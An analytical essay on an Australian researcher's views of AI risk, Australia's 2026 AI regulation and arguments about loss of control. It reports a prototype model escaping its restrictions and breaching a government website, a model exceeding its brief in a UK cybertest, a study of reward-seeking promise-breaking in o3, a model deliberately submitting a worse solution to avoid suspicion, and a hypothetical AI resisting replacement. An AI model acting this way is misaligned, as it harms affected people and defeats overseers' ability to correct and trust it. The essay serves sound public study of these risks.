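An intrusion in June 2026 changed the government's mind about binding rules. A prototype OpenAI model, still in training, got around its restrictions and broke into a section of a government health statistics website that held private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a generic email address that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the effect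 on government systems minor but the delay unacceptable.

In 2019 Williams listed automated hacking among the security risks, which she defines as intentional interference by unauthorised parties. This incident does not quite fit that definition, because there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant to break in. In her scheme it is a safety risk, because the system behaved unpredictably, and a privacy risk, because files were exposed. Her point about companies as regulators fits the incident much better, since for three months OpenAI alone decided whether Australia would find out.

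The incident also counts against her claim that leading in AI is the best protection. Australia had neither built nor imported this model, and a thriving AI industry in Sydney would not have kept it off the website. Better defences might have, and a duty to report would at least have made the incident known sooner.

On 10 November 2026 the government announced such a duty, along with independent testing of frontier models, security controls throughout development, and a regulator able to impose heavy penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. None of this is law yet. The government will add the new rules to a bill on AI standards that it had already promised for early 2027, mainly to deal with data centres and copyright.

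This is much closer to what Williams asked for in 2019, at least for the companies that build the most powerful models. It does less for people subject to ordinary automated decisions. In July ministers had announced a separate list of safety priorities, including a digital duty of care, privacy reform and a look at surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses what it knows about a customer to set the price. IDM's *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* questioned whether the list amounted to a coherent plan. The list includes a framework for automated decisions by government, but a bank that refuses someone a car loan would fall outside it, and outside the measures for frontier AI developers.

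## How does her emphasis compare with warnings about extinction and loss of control?

Most of Williams's writing on AI concerns harms that people can correct afterwards, such as a wrongly refused loan. Other researchers worry more about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Williams is not sceptical about this risk, though her earlier work could give that impression. In October 2025 she signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human at practically every mental task.

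### The argument for existential risk

The argument that people could lose control of AI has four steps. AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, and they may succeed. Nobody knows how to make sure that such a system has the goals its makers intended. A system with different goals would have a reason to resist correction, because it couldn't achieve them if someone switched it off or retrained it. And if it were more capable than the people trying to stop it, they might never regain control.

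Suppose an AI that runs a company's computer network has learned to pursue a high performance score, and the managers decide to replace it. An AI no cleverer than the managers might stall or complain but would still be replaced, while one that could copy itself elsewhere and predict their next move might keep control of the network. Someone can accept that AI will become very capable and still reject the warning about loss of control, perhaps because they expect developers to notice bad goals in weaker systems first and learn to fix them.

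In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In its open letter, quoted by Brookings, the institute asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". That May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, although their companies were competing to build the technology.

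The argument now draws on events as well as theory. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) describes a recent wave of incidents involving misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. She reports that these incidents and faster progress have persuaded a number of researchers and industry leaders that AI development should slow down soon. They fear loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project's researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but they think the delay would give people time to prepare.

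### From a pause to a ban

In 2023, soon after the first open letter, the host of the UNSW Business School podcast asked Williams about a pause. She said it was probably not realistic but "a good idea". She said OpenAI had released ChatGPT before it could determine whether the system was safe, and that even the people who built it did not know if it would "go racist". She expected the next GPT model to be much better than GPT-4 and did not think society was ready. These are reasons to give people time to adjust, and she did not mention extinction.

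Her co-guest Peter Leonard saw "zero chance" of a pause. He cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could raise global GDP by 7%, and argued that something so valuable would happen anyway. He preferred that governments fund responsible development and lead by example. Leonard was right that there would be no pause, and The Decoder reports that the letter had no impact on the industry's pace. Williams answered both the question of whether companies would stop and the separate question of whether they should.

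She also said she would not want a pause if AI could cure cancer tomorrow, but she saw "no inkling" of a breakthrough that could not wait a few months. Her case for a pause therefore depends on what people lose by waiting, and they lose more as AI gets better at medicine.

By 2025 she had a different answer. In an essay for The Conversation, she wrote that medical breakthroughs, scientific discovery and personalised education do not require an uncontrollable superintelligence. If she is right, patients would lose little from a ban. But a system that could find a cure for every common cancer might need abilities close to the ones she wants to prohibit, and she doesn't say how to distinguish a powerful tool from a superintelligence.

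The Future of Life Institute statement that Williams signed calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. Williams called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". But The Decoder quotes Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who also signed, as saying that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

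Russell's reading makes the statement sound like the law on new medicines, which forbids companies to sell a drug until a regulator has approved it and which nobody calls a ban on medicine. But regulators know how to test a drug, while according to Cotra there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. No developer could meet the statement's conditions today, so Williams's word is more accurate for now. She goes too far, though, in saying that the statement calls for superintelligence research to stop. It calls for a prohibition on development, and the scientific consensus it requires could hardly be reached without research.

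### Would a superintelligence take orders too literally?

In her essay, which Asia Times also published, Williams describes the danger of superintelligence as "not malice but mismatch". A superintelligence told to end climate change might decide to eliminate the species producing the greenhouse gases. If told to maximise happiness, it might trap every human brain in an endless loop of pleasure. In *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race*, a longer version for business readers, she attributes the danger to "perfect obedience to imperfect goals".

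These memorable examples make the danger sound easier to avoid than it is. Chatbots in 2026 already understand that someone who wants to end climate change does not want everybody dead, and a superintelligence would understand this better. A perfectly obedient system would also stop when told to. Better-worded instructions would not solve the harder problem, which is a system that understands exactly what people want but learned in training to pursue something else.

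Williams uses the 2008 financial crisis, the spread of Covid through global travel networks, and the cane toads that Australia imported to eat pests to show what happens when systems outgrow our control. These examples are good evidence that people release things they can't take back. They are weaker evidence on whether an AI would deliberately evade control, since cane toads don't change their behavior to deceive inspectors.

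### Two meanings of alignment

In Williams's research on robots, a good machine fits the preferences and expectations of the person using it. For example, it greets people in a way they like and asks what they want before it recommends a restaurant. This is one meaning of alignment, but safety researchers usually use the word to refer to whether a capable system will still pursue what its developers intended when nobody is supervising it.

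A machine can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, an office might train its mail robot on staff ratings, and the robot might learn to pursue high ratings rather than deliver the mail. It stops in the corridor, remembers people's names and promptly brings letters to the staff who rate it, but it doesn't deliver letters to people who never fill in the rating form. A survey of the staff who rate it would miss the problem because they would be delighted with it.

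Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues looked for this kind of behaviour in language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a run of reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. These versions had received no safety training. A model that pursues what its developers intend will behave the same as one that pursues a high score as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers had to find a way to tell the two apart.

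They did this by changing what the models believed. They trained one copy on invented documents that said the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents that said the opposite. They then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over training, which suggests that training made the model much more inclined to do what it believed the grader rewarded.

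The experiment used o3, an old model by late 2026, and safety training might have changed the result. The researchers tested coding tasks and do not assume that models behave the same way elsewhere. They also point out that reading documents about honesty may have made the models more honest in general, since the early version broke fewer promises after reading either set than before. That would not explain why the two late copies behaved so differently from each other. The experiment is still strong evidence that good behaviour can depend on what a model thinks someone will reward.

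### Do her five categories leave out loss of control?

None of the five categories in Williams's 2019 paper explicitly covers an AI system that works against its own operators. The security category covers unauthorised parties, but a company has usually authorised the AI it runs.

She does count unpredictable systems as a safety risk, and her 2023 definition of responsible AI requires continuous monitoring, which does catch real cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test in which one of the company's models went beyond its brief and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The British government institute running the test noticed and published a report, as it should have, but too late to protect the people affected.

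Monitoring is less useful when a system behaves differently because someone is watching. If a lender's model starts refusing good customers after wages rise, the lender can find the problem in its figures because the model does nothing to hide it. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may treat a monitor as another grader to satisfy. They also recount a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a model obtained a test's answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

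Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that hidden, severe misalignment throughout its models is very unlikely, but acknowledges that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in a review for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

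The review was fairly light, and Anthropic could veto its publication, though the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. If the reviewers are right, much of the reassurance will disappear as models improve. By contrast, the lender in Williams's example should benefit from a more capable model, which should make fewer mistakes about who can repay a loan.

So there is a gap in her five categories. It would be more useful to give loss of control its own category than to stretch safety to cover deceptive systems, because loss of control needs a different response. More testing will usually expose a careless system, but a deceptive one needs tests that it can't recognise, and limits on what it can do if it passes them dishonestly.

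Williams came close to this criticism herself in the Asia Times version of her essay, where she wrote that efforts to manage AI had for years focused on bias, privacy and jobs, and had failed to address the risks of superintelligent agents. That description fits her own 2019 paper fairly well, but she doesn't mention it.

### Evidence and remedies

The woman with the out-of-date income figure is an identifiable victim, and she can prove her case with a payslip. A superintelligence might harm everyone at an unknown date, and people can't wait for the first case before deciding what to do. They have to rely on experiments on weaker systems, historical comparisons and expert judgment, which varies a lot. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within three decades at 10–20%. Williams gives no figure of her own in either essay, which seems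 wise while the science is so young.

Her remedies differ for the same reason. An appeals process would be useless after extinction, so Williams wants to prohibit systems that could cause it before anyone builds them.

Williams closes her business essay with much milder practical advice. She recommends that boards decide where human judgment keeps authority over AI, that technology chiefs record what each system is for and who supervises it, and that compliance teams test whether its objectives could conflict with human welfare. She advises investors to treat concentrated AI power as a business risk, and policymakers and industry bodies to support scientific consensus, public participation and safeguards that apply across borders.

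A bank that followed this advice would probably treat its customers better, but it would do little to stop a laboratory from building a superintelligence. Its compliance team also could not learn much about the hidden goals of a model the bank rents. Only the advice to policymakers is directly relevant to a ban, and Williams doesn't say who would enforce one or how inspectors would recognise a forbidden system.

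Her position is also in tension with her hopes for Australia. In the same essay she says companies are racing because they believe that whoever leads in superintelligence will shape the global order. In 2019 she used nearly the same belief to argue that Australia should hurry to lead in AI. She can avoid a contradiction by asking Australia to lead only in controllable systems, which is what her 2025 essays suggest. But a government that accepts her premise about power will find it hard to give up the systems that would bring the most power.

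### Other Australian researchers

In September 2026, The Point reviewed a book by an author it calls Walsh, almost certainly Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW. According to the review, he takes existential threats seriously but accuses AI's boosters of overrating intelligence and overlooking power. Williams puts more weight on intelligence in her essays, where she treats human intelligence as the force that reshaped the planet and fears something with more of it. On Walsh's view, it also matters what people let an AI control, since a brilliant system without money, staff or access to other machines would first have to get them from somebody. Williams's earlier worries about companies that gather data and market power are closer to his position than her paperclip-style examples.

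Australian academics disagreed about existential risk from AI when she signed the statement. Seventeen days earlier, The Conversation had asked five researchers *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), and three said no. Aaron Snoswell, who answered no, called current systems "stochastic parrots", meaning they imitate patterns without understanding them, and said the real risk was poor human choices. Niusha Shafiabady, who answered yes, thought more capable AI could erode human control. She cited surveys in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction-level outcomes this century at about 5%.

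The disagreement was more complicated than the three-to-two vote suggests. Seyedali Mirjalili said yes, but he worried more about people using AI in war and surveillance than about AI taking over. Sarah Vivienne Bentley said no, arguing that any threat would come from the humans who write, fund and regulate AI. Both think the danger comes from people, and they differ mostly on whether to call it a threat from AI. Williams's view is closest to Shafiabady's, though Williams's 2019 concern about surveillance and attacks on infrastructure overlaps with Mirjalili's.

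Simon Coghlan, who also said no, argued that models lack a reliable grasp of logic and facts. A year of very fast progress has weakened that objection. It also matters less than it seems, because a system doesn't need human-like understanding to do damage. The model in the British test affected real people whether or not it understood what it was doing.

Coghlan also objected that talk of superintelligence distracts from biased decisions, lost jobs and copyright infringement. Noema published a similar argument in 2023, adding that work on present harms could also reduce the long-term danger. Williams now makes nearly the opposite complaint, that attention to present harms left the larger danger unaddressed.

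Australia's recent history doesn't support either complaint very well. The government dropped its planned guardrails in 2025 for reasons that had little to do with concern about extinction. Alarm about a frontier model then revived regulation that ordinary harms had not been enough to bring about.
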